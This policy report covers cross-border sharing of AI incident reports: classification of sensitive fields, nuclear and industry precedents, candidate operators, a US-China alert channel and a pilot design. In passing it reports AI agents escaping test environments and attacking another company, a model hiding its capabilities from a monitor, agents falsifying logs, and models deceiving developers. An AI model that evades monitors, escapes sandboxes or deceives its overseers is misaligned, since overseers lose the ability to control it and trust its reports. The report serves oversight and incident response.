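The Traffic Light Protocol requires a recipient to get explicit permission from the source before sharing a message more widely than its label allows. Intelligence services follow a similar rule. The AI Act is weaker on this point because it only requires an authority to consult the authority that supplied the information.

Governments are more willing to send sensitive reports when they can veto further sharing, but a veto can also block a warning. Suppose the United States tells Britain in confidence that someone has stolen a model's weights, and Britain then finds the copy running in Kenya. If American officials refuse permission to share the report, or do not answer over a weekend, Kenya will get no warning while the model runs on its servers.

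Intelligence reports often use a "tear line" to separate details meant for a few readers, above the line, from text that is safe to pass on, below it. Every urgent alert in an AI channel could have one. The sender would put the event type, the time of the last known activity and what to look for below the line. Recipients could forward that part to any country in danger without asking, and the veto on forwarding would apply only to the rest.

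### Waiting for a fix

Software researchers commonly give a vendor about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish its details. This delay suits flaws in the ordinary software around a model better than weaknesses in the model itself. If users can bypass a model's safeguards with persuasive prompts, the developer may need to retrain it, and retraining may not fully work. If the model has open weights, existing copies will keep the weakness permanently.

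A rule that withholds reports until a weakness is fixed could keep some of them secret indefinitely. The channel should set a maximum delay, such as 90 days, and let the sender ask for an extension with reasons. The delay should apply only to the details someone would need to exploit the weakness, so that other governments can learn at once that it exists and which systems to take offline.

Some fixes take minutes. Anthropic had overlooked the internet access on its test machines. One sentence reporting this would have been enough for another company to check its own machines, and delaying the warning would have protected nobody.

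### Summaries without names

The simplest technique is to delete the developer's name. This works when many organisations could have written the report, but only a handful could have written one about a frontier model, so readers may still be able to identify the developer.

Facts that seem harmless on their own can together identify a company that a summary leaves unnamed. Suppose eight companies in the world build frontier AI models, and a summary says that one company's agent escaped during a test of hacking skills, that a contractor ran the test, and that the company then suspended all similar tests for a week. If each fact is true of half the remaining companies, the first leaves four candidates, the second two, and the third one.

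If a summary describes an unnamed hospital in a country with 8,192 hospitals, a reader would need 13 facts to identify it, assuming each fact rules out half of the remaining hospitals. Most summaries contain fewer than 13 such facts.

In practice, the developer is easier to identify than the arithmetic implies, because some readers know things that aren't in the summary. A competitor can rule itself out, and a customer may remember the week when the tests stopped. Also removing the details that such readers could recognize would leave something like "an AI agent got out of a test", which other developers could not learn from.

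California's first annual summary may make companies identifiable even if it doesn't name them. If it counts one case in which a model deceived its developer, readers will try to guess which of a few companies was involved. Combining several years of data would help, but the state must report every year.

Recipients need the model's name to check their own systems, so the channel should keep the developer's name and limit who can read it. It should remove the names of victims and customers by default, because they are hard to guess among thousands of possible ones and other governments rarely need to know, for example, which hospital was affected.

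### How nuclear regulators share reactor reports

Nuclear regulators made the same choice with the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which collects reports on safety-related events at nuclear power plants. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started the system, and the IAEA opened it to its own members in 1983. It had 37 participating countries in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*.

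The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* sets out the rules of the reporting system, and its guidelines describe how the system began. Each country names a coordinator, who collects reports at home and passes on those from abroad. A short report should arrive within a month of the event and a detailed one normally within three. The detailed report names the plant, its operator and the reactor's manufacturer, and gives the possible causes and lessons.

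Under the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines*, last revised in 2022, every report is "Restricted" by default. The authority that receives it decides who else in its country may read it for official purposes. A reporting country can ask for the stricter grade "Confidential", which limits the report to organisations and people on an agreed list. Any further distribution needs the reporting country's permission.

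NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes the more recent practice, in which users of the system get passwords according to what they need to know. The agencies believe that restricted access encourages people to be open about what went wrong. IAEA (2022) still invited industry to the part of that year's meeting on recent events, but reserved the analytical part for the national coordinators.

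The agencies publish a volume of lessons for the public every few years. They drew on 246 reports for the 2015–2017 edition and avoided comparing countries or reactor types in it. One lesson was that nuclear plants needed to oversee their contractors better, which was also a lesson of last summer's AI incidents. A reader can act on that advice without knowing which plants it came from.

In 2020 the membership included the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan. This is the most encouraging part for AI, because these governments use one database of named reactor events despite their deep distrust of one another.

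Countries file few reports, and the number fell from 231 in 1985 to 77 in 2018. With about 450 reactors running, the 2018 figure is roughly one report per reactor every six years. The agencies warn that the counts do not measure safety, so the fall could reflect safer plants, stricter selection or less candour. Reporting is voluntary, and each coordinator decides which events are of international interest. The agencies also note that events similar to earlier ones kept occurring, which suggests that plants did not always act on the reports they had read. Restricted access may make people more willing to report, but a channel for AI also needs legal duties to report.

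The nuclear system also avoids the information that is hardest to share. IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* leaves out nuclear security, mainly because some of that information may be confidential. Nuclear regulators can fairly easily separate safety incidents, such as a leaking pipe, from security incidents, such as a break-in. With frontier models, the two often overlap, as when an agent finds a security flaw as an unintended result of its training and then uses it against another company.

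### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers have a smaller arrangement of their own. The voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers three categories of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines as follows:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), poisoned training data |
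| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, autonomy |

The agreement also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses tied to safety and security, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may use a rival's jailbreak to test its own model, but not to advertise against the rival. Governments would do well to copy this restriction, because a developer would be more willing to report if the receiving states promised not to use the report in trade negotiations or to help their own companies compete.

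The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that in the first year members shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says this helped members make their models safer, but gives no numbers or examples that an outsider could check.

The Forum's three categories, which are flaws in models, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities, also do not cover a contractor leaving a test machine connected to the internet. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public announcement. This suggests that the agreement had not produced an effective warning by then, although members may have shared some information about such tests.

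Competition law also limits sharing, because companies that exchange information can attract suspicion that they are fixing a market. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that official guidance on a planned exchange often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. In July, U.S. Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to settle how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Governments do not compete for customers, so a channel between them would raise this problem mainly when an authority passed one developer's report to another developer.

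The agreement also serves commercial and national rivalry. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train their models on the outputs of American models. Chinese developers therefore seem unlikely to join. No start-ups are members either, according to Just Security, and the Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting. A channel between governments would therefore reach countries and companies that the agreement does not.

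### Sorting information by what a leak would do

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a way to classify information that the British and American AI safety institutes might share with the international network of such institutes. It sorts information that would be useful to share by two criteria. The first is whether the information could be commercially sensitive or belong to a company. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or otherwise endanger national security.

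If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. Thurnherr calls this class "No Brainers" and includes definitions of AI incidents in it. If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institutes should not share it with the network, though they might share it with particular allies. Everything else, such as detailed methods for testing dangerous capabilities, falls in a "Gray Area" and needs a decision each time.

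Thurnherr puts reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers in the "High Trust" class, because a detailed report could show a thief how to steal a model. Taken literally, this would keep most important reports out of a wide channel. But the paper also suggests that less detailed versions could be shared, and recommends splitting its broad categories into finer ones. The fields of a report form provide these finer categories. The answer to both questions is no for an entry such as "Loss of control, 11 July, still active", but yes for the logs from the same incident.

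The method needs one change for incidents, because Thurnherr compares the benefits and risks of sharing mostly over the long run, while an urgent alert can prevent harm within hours. For each sensitive field, officials should therefore also ask how a recipient could use it to protect people. If the account name that a runaway agent uses would let Brazil shut down the agent's servers, the benefit may outweigh a small risk. If nobody can name such a use, officials can withhold the field.

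### Would a shared report help a rival?

Suppose an American developer finds that its unreleased model can break into power companies and can hide this from a monitor. A rival government that read the full report would learn that such a model is possible. That knowledge alone could help it stop spending money on methods that don't work. Thurnherr warns that leaked test results can guide competitors to research they had not thought promising. The report might also show how to get the model past its monitor, and the rival could try the same technique on models that American companies and agencies use.

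Limiting the channel to friendly countries reduces the danger but does not remove it. If each of 20 governments had a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 33%. With five governments, it would be about 10%. The real probabilities are unknown, but adding recipients increases the risk. A shared database would also be an attractive target for spies because the reports in it reveal more together than separately.

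One reply is that rivals can already read much of this information, though this applies only to what companies have published. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models in the July breach also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, so a confidential report that repeated this would give little away. But companies choose how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, and what they leave out may be the most sensitive part.

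Rivals do exchange safety information when accidents threaten them all, as countries with civilian nuclear reactors have done. Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reported in September that the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Officials who make such a proposal must think that some facts are safe to share even with their main rival. The comparison with reactors is limited, however, because countries had been building civilian reactors for decades when they began to share, and a report on a faulty valve does not help anyone overtake the sender.

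A warning about an incident seldom needs to include sensitive details. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer's account describes what happened, when, and on which system. Other developers can learn from it to block live government sites during tests, but they learn almost nothing about how to build a better model.

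The objection therefore applies to test scores for unreleased models, methods for bringing out dangerous capabilities, and instructions for repeating an attack, but not to the type of event, its dates, or whether the danger is over. It applies to only some entries in the safeguards field. "Monitoring failed" is safe to send to every member, but an exact description of what the monitor missed should go only to governments whose developers use a similar monitor, preferably after the flaw is fixed.

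Officials may be tempted to cite national security to withhold a report that is merely embarrassing. American classification law forbids this, but the rule does not apply to an official who leaves a field out. Each field marked "withheld" should therefore come with a general reason, such as "unfixed weakness" or "intelligence source", and a date on which the sender will review the decision. Recipients could then see whether a government withholds far more than others.

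The table below gives default classes for the main types of information. "Widely" means every government in the channel, and "trusted states" means those with a binding confidentiality arrangement.

| Information | Default class | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event, dates, whether the danger is over | Widely | None for urgent alerts |
| Harm grade and number of people affected | Widely | Leave out figures that would identify a victim |
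| Developer, model name and stage | Widely if the model is public | Trusted states if the model's existence is secret, unless it is loose |
| Kinds of safeguards that failed | Widely | Broad categories only |
| General lessons and remedies | Widely, then to the public | Publish after the investigation |
| Signs of an intrusion to look for | Widely | Trusted states if they would reveal a source |
| Accounts and servers an agent is using | Trusted states | Also any country that has to act on them |
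| Unfixed flaw in shared software | Trusted states and the software's maker | Widely after a fix, or after 90 days |
| How an agent got past a particular monitor | Trusted states | Only those whose developers use a similar monitor |
| Test results for an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities | Not at all | A general warning to trusted states if someone has stolen the model |
| Names of victims and customers | Not at all | With their consent, or if a country has to contact them |
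| Full logs and steps to repeat an attack | Not at all | Joint investigations, under a separate agreement |
| Internal messages and legal advice | Not at all | Courts and regulators obtain them under their own laws |
| Training methods, source code and model weights | Not at all | None |
| Intelligence sources and methods | Not at all | Intelligence services share them through their own channels |

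## Choosing the members and the operator of the channel

Between September and November 2026, governments agreed three times that they should tell each other about serious AI incidents. None of the three texts names an operator for a channel or requires a government to send anyone a report.

### What governments have agreed

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, together with leaders or foreign ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They ask governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution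 that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The passage on incidents doesn't define "serious" or specify who should share with whom, so a government could argue that it had complied by publishing an annual summary.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more specific proposal on 28 October at a virtual meeting for the Call's signatories, who by then included 22 countries. In a pilot, interested countries would test common categories, an agreed set of facts and a secure way to exchange them before considering a wider framework. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says participation would be voluntary. The pilot would also cover failures and near misses that governments and businesses notice as users of AI, even when no law requires a report. Wong suggested leaving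 the practical work to small groups of countries from different regions, according to AsiaOne.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Macron. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The paragraph on how to do this is much weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning their incident classifications, sharing timely information, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A government could arguably meet this commitment by holding one meeting on the question.

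The declaration is more useful on scope. It covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "precursor signals" of serious harm, so it includes near misses, which the EU's reporting duty leaves out. It also calls for rapid alert systems to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

Five countries signed both texts:

- **Both:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway
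- **The Call only, at its launch:** Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission
- **The Paris Declaration only:** France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom

The Paris list comes from the Dutch government and is dated 10 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier, lists only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names four civil society groups and ten companies. The Dutch page names nine of those companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) but not Sakana AI.

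The United States and China signed neither text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. Google and Meta are also missing from the list of signatories, so OpenAI and Anthropic are the only signatories among the four developers whose models escaped during tests. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force. The complaint is fair with regard to incidents, because the text would not have required any signatory to warn another about the Hugging Face breach.

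In October, several countries held a closed-door meeting with Anthropic and OpenAI at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore and asked for faster reporting when someone uses AI systems in cyberattacks, according to Ng (2026) in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) describes the same effort as a search for early warning of threats. If each country negotiates its own arrangement with each company, developers will have a long list of people to call during an emergency.

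The follow-up has been modest so far. After the October meeting, Finland and Norway announced expert-level talks among interested countries but gave no timetable, and their statement did not say that anyone had accepted Singapore's pilot. Norway plans to follow up the Call in 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing good practice on AI security and testing, but the statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention incident reports. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

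### Five possible operators

The operator would keep the list of contacts, number each event and maintain the common record. It would also have to get urgent alerts to the right people within hours, including at night and at weekends. Few organisations are good at both record-keeping and urgent alerting.

| Operator | Membership | Secrecy | Technical skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and its Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries, without China | Publishes most of its AI work; would need new rules | Strong on classification; does not test frontier models | Slow; works through committees |
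| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the US and the EU, without China | Small enough to agree on rules, but has no law of its own | The best of the five on model behaviour | Fast when two institutes know each other; no common duty desk |
| EU AI Office with partner states | 27 EU countries, plus others by agreement | Binding confidentiality rules | Receives reports that developers must file | Would need a duty desk |
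| New UN body | Potentially 193 states | Difficult with so many members | Would have to recruit | Years to set up |
| National cybersecurity response teams | Most countries, including China | Familiar labels and encrypted contacts | Strong on intrusions, weak on model behaviour | Hours |

The OECD has the best claim to the classification, since it wrote the definitions and the form that other governments would start from. But the Global Partnership, which had approved the form in 2024, did not make incidents a priority at its Council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The official summary, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), lists key projects on subjects such as computing capacity, agentic AI and agriculture, but none on incident reporting. The closest is a plan to get more companies to report under the Hiroshima Process, but those reports describe how a company manages risk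 in general, not particular events.

The Council met five months before the Hugging Face breach, so its members may have changed their views since. Singapore's digital minister co-chaired the meeting, and Singapore could put its own pilot on the agenda of the next one.

The International Network is a group of government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AISI. Its staff would be better able than anyone at the OECD to understand a report about an agent that deceived its monitor. However, the Paris Declaration mentions the Network only as a way to make evaluations more comparable. Although the institutes would be good advisers to a channel, they could not be sure of receiving the reports, because most of them cannot require developers to report.

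American developers that sell their models in Europe have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, so a channel that includes the Office would receive some American reports even if the US government did not join. The European Commission already runs a round-the-clock system in which EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland warn each other about unsafe food, and an AI channel with partner states could work in a similar way.

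The Office also investigates and fines developers, so a British or Canadian official who learned of a near miss in confidence may hesitate to report it there. A separate unit with its own files would help, though the Office would need to explain publicly when its investigators could see those files.

A UN body would fit the Call's third request and could include China and the many countries that belong to no AI club. But it would arrive late. States adopted the nuclear notification convention within five months of Chernobyl because the IAEA already existed and could receive the notices. AI has no such agency, and negotiations over a new one's mandate, budget and headquarters could easily take years.

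National cybersecurity response teams already exchange warnings at night and at weekends, and the Paris Declaration suggests a role for them. They know how to trace an intrusion and whom to call at a hosting company, but they would lack the expertise to handle a model that falsifies its logs without breaking into anything.

The response teams and the OECD should therefore split the work. The response teams can carry urgent alerts, with the testing institutes on call to explain the model's behaviour. The OECD can maintain the classification and, once it has secrecy rules, keep the learning reports. Both would use the same event number, so that readers can match an alert to a learning report filed three months later. This arrangement needs a small secretariat to keep the contact list and issue the numbers, but no new organisation.

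### The channel between the United States and China

American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies build the best open-weight ones. Neither government has joined the wider efforts, but the two have begun with a channel of their own.

At a summit in Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a new round of AI talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York. The talks produced a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Less than a week later, both governments announced that they would set up a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater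 Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The statements differ mainly in vocabulary, because the White House now calls AI "super intelligence" and so writes of "SI incidents".

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent described it in a speech in New York. The next round of the dialogue was due that month.

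The hard part is agreeing on the threshold for a serious incident. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the United States and China had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, or whether one side can set the threshold alone. China insisted on equal terms. The US Treasury under Bessent led for the Americans, while China had not clearly named an office to take the calls.

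The most detailed public proposal, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, predates the agreement and presents early findings from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The paper defines an incident more narrowly than the OECD does, as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes gradual problems, such as a model that slowly gets worse.

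| The channel would carry | The channel would exclude |
|---|---|
| Malfunctions and loss of control | Attacks clearly attributed to either state |
| Theft of model weights by third parties | Arguments about who was responsible |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Intelligence |
| Unintended effects in the other country | Disputes over AI policy in general |

Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary because neither government is likely to accept a duty that the other could enforce. They use the word "notification" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. They also worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, but neither side would have much to bargain with if the channel benefited both about equally.

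Karson and Koh base their case for routine use on the record of older hotlines. American calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left a military phone link unused during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Calls on that link also require 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for a runaway AI agent. Karson and Koh therefore propose regular exchanges when nothing is wrong. They also propose civilian hosts, because governments often suspend military contacts to show displeasure. One option would be to pair the US State Department and CAISI, the American body that tests frontier models, with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator.

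*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for regular contact before an emergency. Such contact would ensure that the phone numbers work and that the officials know each other. It would not help much if a leader ordered those officials not to answer, which may be what happened in 1999 and 2001. It could still make such an order less likely, because a government that depends on the channel for useful technical warnings would lose them by closing it.

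A shorter, undated brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would also keep the system voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, but it suggests poor triggers for reporting. Governments would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. An agent that deleted a mid-sized company's orders could cause a loss of that size in a day, so the two governments would spend their time on ordinary accidents. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report if nobody had used them yet.

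An episode from spring 2026 shows how hard it will be to decide which incidents belong in the channel. Huxiu, relaying a CNN story based on four sources, says that American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and that it falsely reported the ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst noticed the error. The Pentagon declined to comment. The malfunction could have hurt people in another country, so it seems to belong in the channel, but explaining it would have meant discussing military intelligence. If soldiers had boarded the ship, a quick message that a faulty AI report was to blame might have mattered a great deal.

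Mistrust will also limit what each side sends. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to say little. The channel is more likely to last if its messages are short and contain only the type of event, when it was last active, and what the other side should look for.

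Other governments have an interest in those messages too, so the two governments should use the same event types as everyone else and let each other forward the basic facts to any country in danger.

### A small group or a wide one

A small group can start sooner because its members can agree on rules in weeks. They can also know each other's duty officers and keep secrets more easily. Karson and Koh similarly prefer two parties because each extra government brings its own agenda and makes coordination harder.

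A channel limited to the few countries with frontier developers would miss much of what those developers' models do. The first evidence of a loose agent may turn up wherever it can rent a server or find a badly protected computer. Suppose a bank in Freetown notices that something has been probing its payment system in an odd, methodical way for three days. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer, but the bank's logs might match a British company's record of an agent that went missing on the first of those days, a match neither country could find alone.

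States without frontier developers can also contribute warnings about failures in languages that developers test poorly, and reports from their own hospitals and ministries, which is the gap Wong wants to fill. Most importantly, they have legal power over the servers on their territory. If an agent is running in a data centre in Nairobi, Kenyan authorities can order the company to switch off the machines, whereas American authorities could only request this.

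In return, these states would learn which models and systems to check, and would receive lessons from incidents they could never have investigated themselves. They would also have someone to call when they find something they don't understand.

Many developing countries would need help first. At a panel in February 2026, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that they need early training and partnerships with richer countries, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that rules have little effect without agencies to enforce them, and said that Southeast Asia needs regional institutions.

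A country can join the channel without full AI regulation if it has one contact who answers at any hour and can reach its hosting companies and hospitals. Several small countries could share overnight staff, and Southeast Asia would be a sensible place to try this.

There is also a political reason to include them. The Forum of Small States at the UN has about 108 members (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*), more than half of all UN member states. If a dozen rich countries warned only each other, most of the world's governments would have little reason to act quickly when one of those countries needed a server switched off.

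The channel could have two levels of membership. Any state with a working point of contact could send reports and receive the part of an alert that is safe to forward, while the sensitive fields would normally stay within a smaller group of trusted states.

The absence of the United States matters more than that of any small state, because most frontier developers are there. The AI Office's reports would fill part of the gap. New York's new office may also be free to send reports abroad from January 2027, but probably only under an informal arrangement, because the US Constitution restricts formal agreements between a state and a foreign government. The channel can also contact developers directly. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, and governments could reasonably ask each of them to name a contact who can be reached at any hour.

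### A one-year pilot

Singapore's proposal does not specify the details. A workable pilot could start with eight members: Singapore, Norway, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Kenya and the European Commission.

Singapore proposed the idea and could host the secretariat. Norway and Finland already lead the expert talks, the Commission receives mandatory reports, and the UK has AISI. Including Kenya, a founding member of the International Network, would show whether the channel works for a country without a frontier developer. In winter, normal office hours in Singapore, Amsterdam and Ottawa together cover 21 hours of a weekday, and a duty officer in Vancouver could cover the other three.

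The scope should follow the Paris wording on serious cyber and AI control incidents and their precursors. This covers loss of control over a model or agent, stolen weights, agents that attack computer systems, models that deceive their developers, and serious near misses of each kind. Deepfakes and harmful chatbot conversations would stay out for the first year because they are so numerous that they would make other incidents hard to find. Military incidents would stay out too. Help with weapons of mass destruction should eventually be an automatic trigger, but intelligence services should handle such cases until the channel has a record of keeping information secret.

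| Months | What the members do |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Name contacts; adopt the event types, the report form and the labels for secrecy; promise not to use reports in trade negotiations |
| 3 | Convert ten cases from summer 2026 separately and compare the results; answer two unannounced test alerts, one of them at a weekend |
| 4–11 | Exchange real alerts and learning reports, at first only with facts that no confidentiality law protects |
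| 12 | Publish the results and decide whether to widen the channel |

The third row makes an early start possible. The Commission needs a confidentiality arrangement that may take most of the year to negotiate, but it can share other facts in the meantime. Members should add the sensitive fields only once the arrangement is in force. If a real emergency happens in the second month, they should use the contact list rather than wait for the fourth month.

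Eight months of real exchange would probably be enough to learn something. Roughly ten cases of agent misbehaviour, including the test incidents, became public between July and September 2026. At a similar rate, the pilot would handle a couple of dozen, plus any near misses its members report from their own use of AI. If far fewer arrived, the members would have to find out whether the models had improved or reports had not been shared.

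The members should fix the test for widening before they start, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. Four conditions seem reasonable:

1. Contacts answered at least 90% of alerts and drills within two hours, counted across all members.
2. When members converted the same case separately, they chose the same event type at least eight times out of ten.
3. At least three reports led a recipient to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as pausing a test or checking a server.
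4. No member passed on a report against its label or used one for commercial advantage.

The first condition counts individual answers because a channel that works quite well could still fail a rule that everyone must answer every alert. If each of eight contacts answers in time on 95% of occasions, and their failures are independent, all eight will answer in time for only 66% of alerts.

The fourth condition is necessary but proves little. Even if each member had an alarming 10% chance of leaking something during the year, there would be a 43% chance of no leaks. Members should therefore not treat a first year without leaks as a reason to share everything with everyone.

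If the pilot meets all four conditions, the inner group could grow to about 15 members, starting with Japan, France, Germany and Australia, and any state with a working contact could join the wider circle. If it fails only the second, the categories probably need rewriting, and the same eight members could try again for six months. Failing the third would be more worrying, because officials would have spent a year exchanging reports that nobody used.

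A pilot that began in early 2027 could have interim results by the autumn, in time for Norway's work with the Nordic and Baltic countries and perhaps for the G20 under Britain's presidency. The G20 matters most because the United States and China both belong to it. A declaration is unlikely to persuade them to join a channel designed without them, but a year of alerts that reached the right people and did not leak would be more persuasive. The two countries could begin by sending and accepting urgent alerts through their own response teams, without access to the common record.

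## Investigating incidents and checking whether the channel works

Even if a channel delivers every alert on time, it may not prevent incidents if nobody finds out why they happen or fixes the causes. The law does little to ensure either. GovAI points out that the EU does not require outside investigations of incidents, and that the investigations after the summer's events were voluntary and limited in scope.

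### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief asks lawmakers for seven changes. Each would address a failure that the summer exposed, and most would cost developers something:

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold | Staff time to write up many more events |
| Include training, testing and internal use | The EU's exemption for work before release leaves room for doubt | Closer monitoring of test machines; revealing unreleased models |
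| Investigate serious cases independently | OpenAI chose who would investigate it | Fees, staff time and access for outsiders |
| Make agents easier to attribute | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it | Systems for labelling and tracing agents' traffic |
| Specify what data to preserve | Outsiders cannot check a company's account without logs | Storage, security and privacy protection |
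| Pilot safe harbours | OpenAI faced a subpoena after disclosing its breach, while Google stayed silent for months | Very little |
| Require fixes, check them and share the lessons | Several developers had trouble in tests involving the same contractor | Delays while repairs take place |

A frontier developer could afford to report its near misses, even though they far outnumber harmful incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, a developer with three harmful incidents a year would have 900 near misses. If each took two hours to write up, the work would take one employee about a year. A severity threshold would sharply reduce the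 number of reports.

The alternative is to wait until a company knows that an event was dangerous. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that officials often need the report to find out whether it was. They add that Illinois's SB 315 has the same gap because it defines reportable incidents exactly as California and New York do.

US federal agencies have already moved in GovAI's direction on training and testing. According to Hoefer, three of them published practices in October for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Under these practices, an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices define near misses separately. They would cover the summer's breaches better than the state laws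 do, but they are voluntary.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much a small outside team can achieve. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor carried it out, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They changed the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked, but they worked at the request of the company concerned and concentrated on one week.

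Arnold and Llerena say a fuller investigation should establish how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the models towards such behaviour, how the models' safeguards differed from those of public products, whether anything similar had happened before, and what remains uncertain. Ten investigators working for six months, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $1.5 million. That is 0.3% of the $500 million in revenue at which California treats a developer as large. Companies will probably object less to the cost than to letting outsiders see an unreleased model and internal messages.

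Developers could start to improve attribution by sending all their agents' traffic through a gateway that adds a signed code. A company under attack would send the code to an authority, which could look up the developer. But an agent that breaks out through a software flaw may also bypass the gateway, so developers also need records that let them determine within an hour whether any of their agents contacted a given address at a given time.

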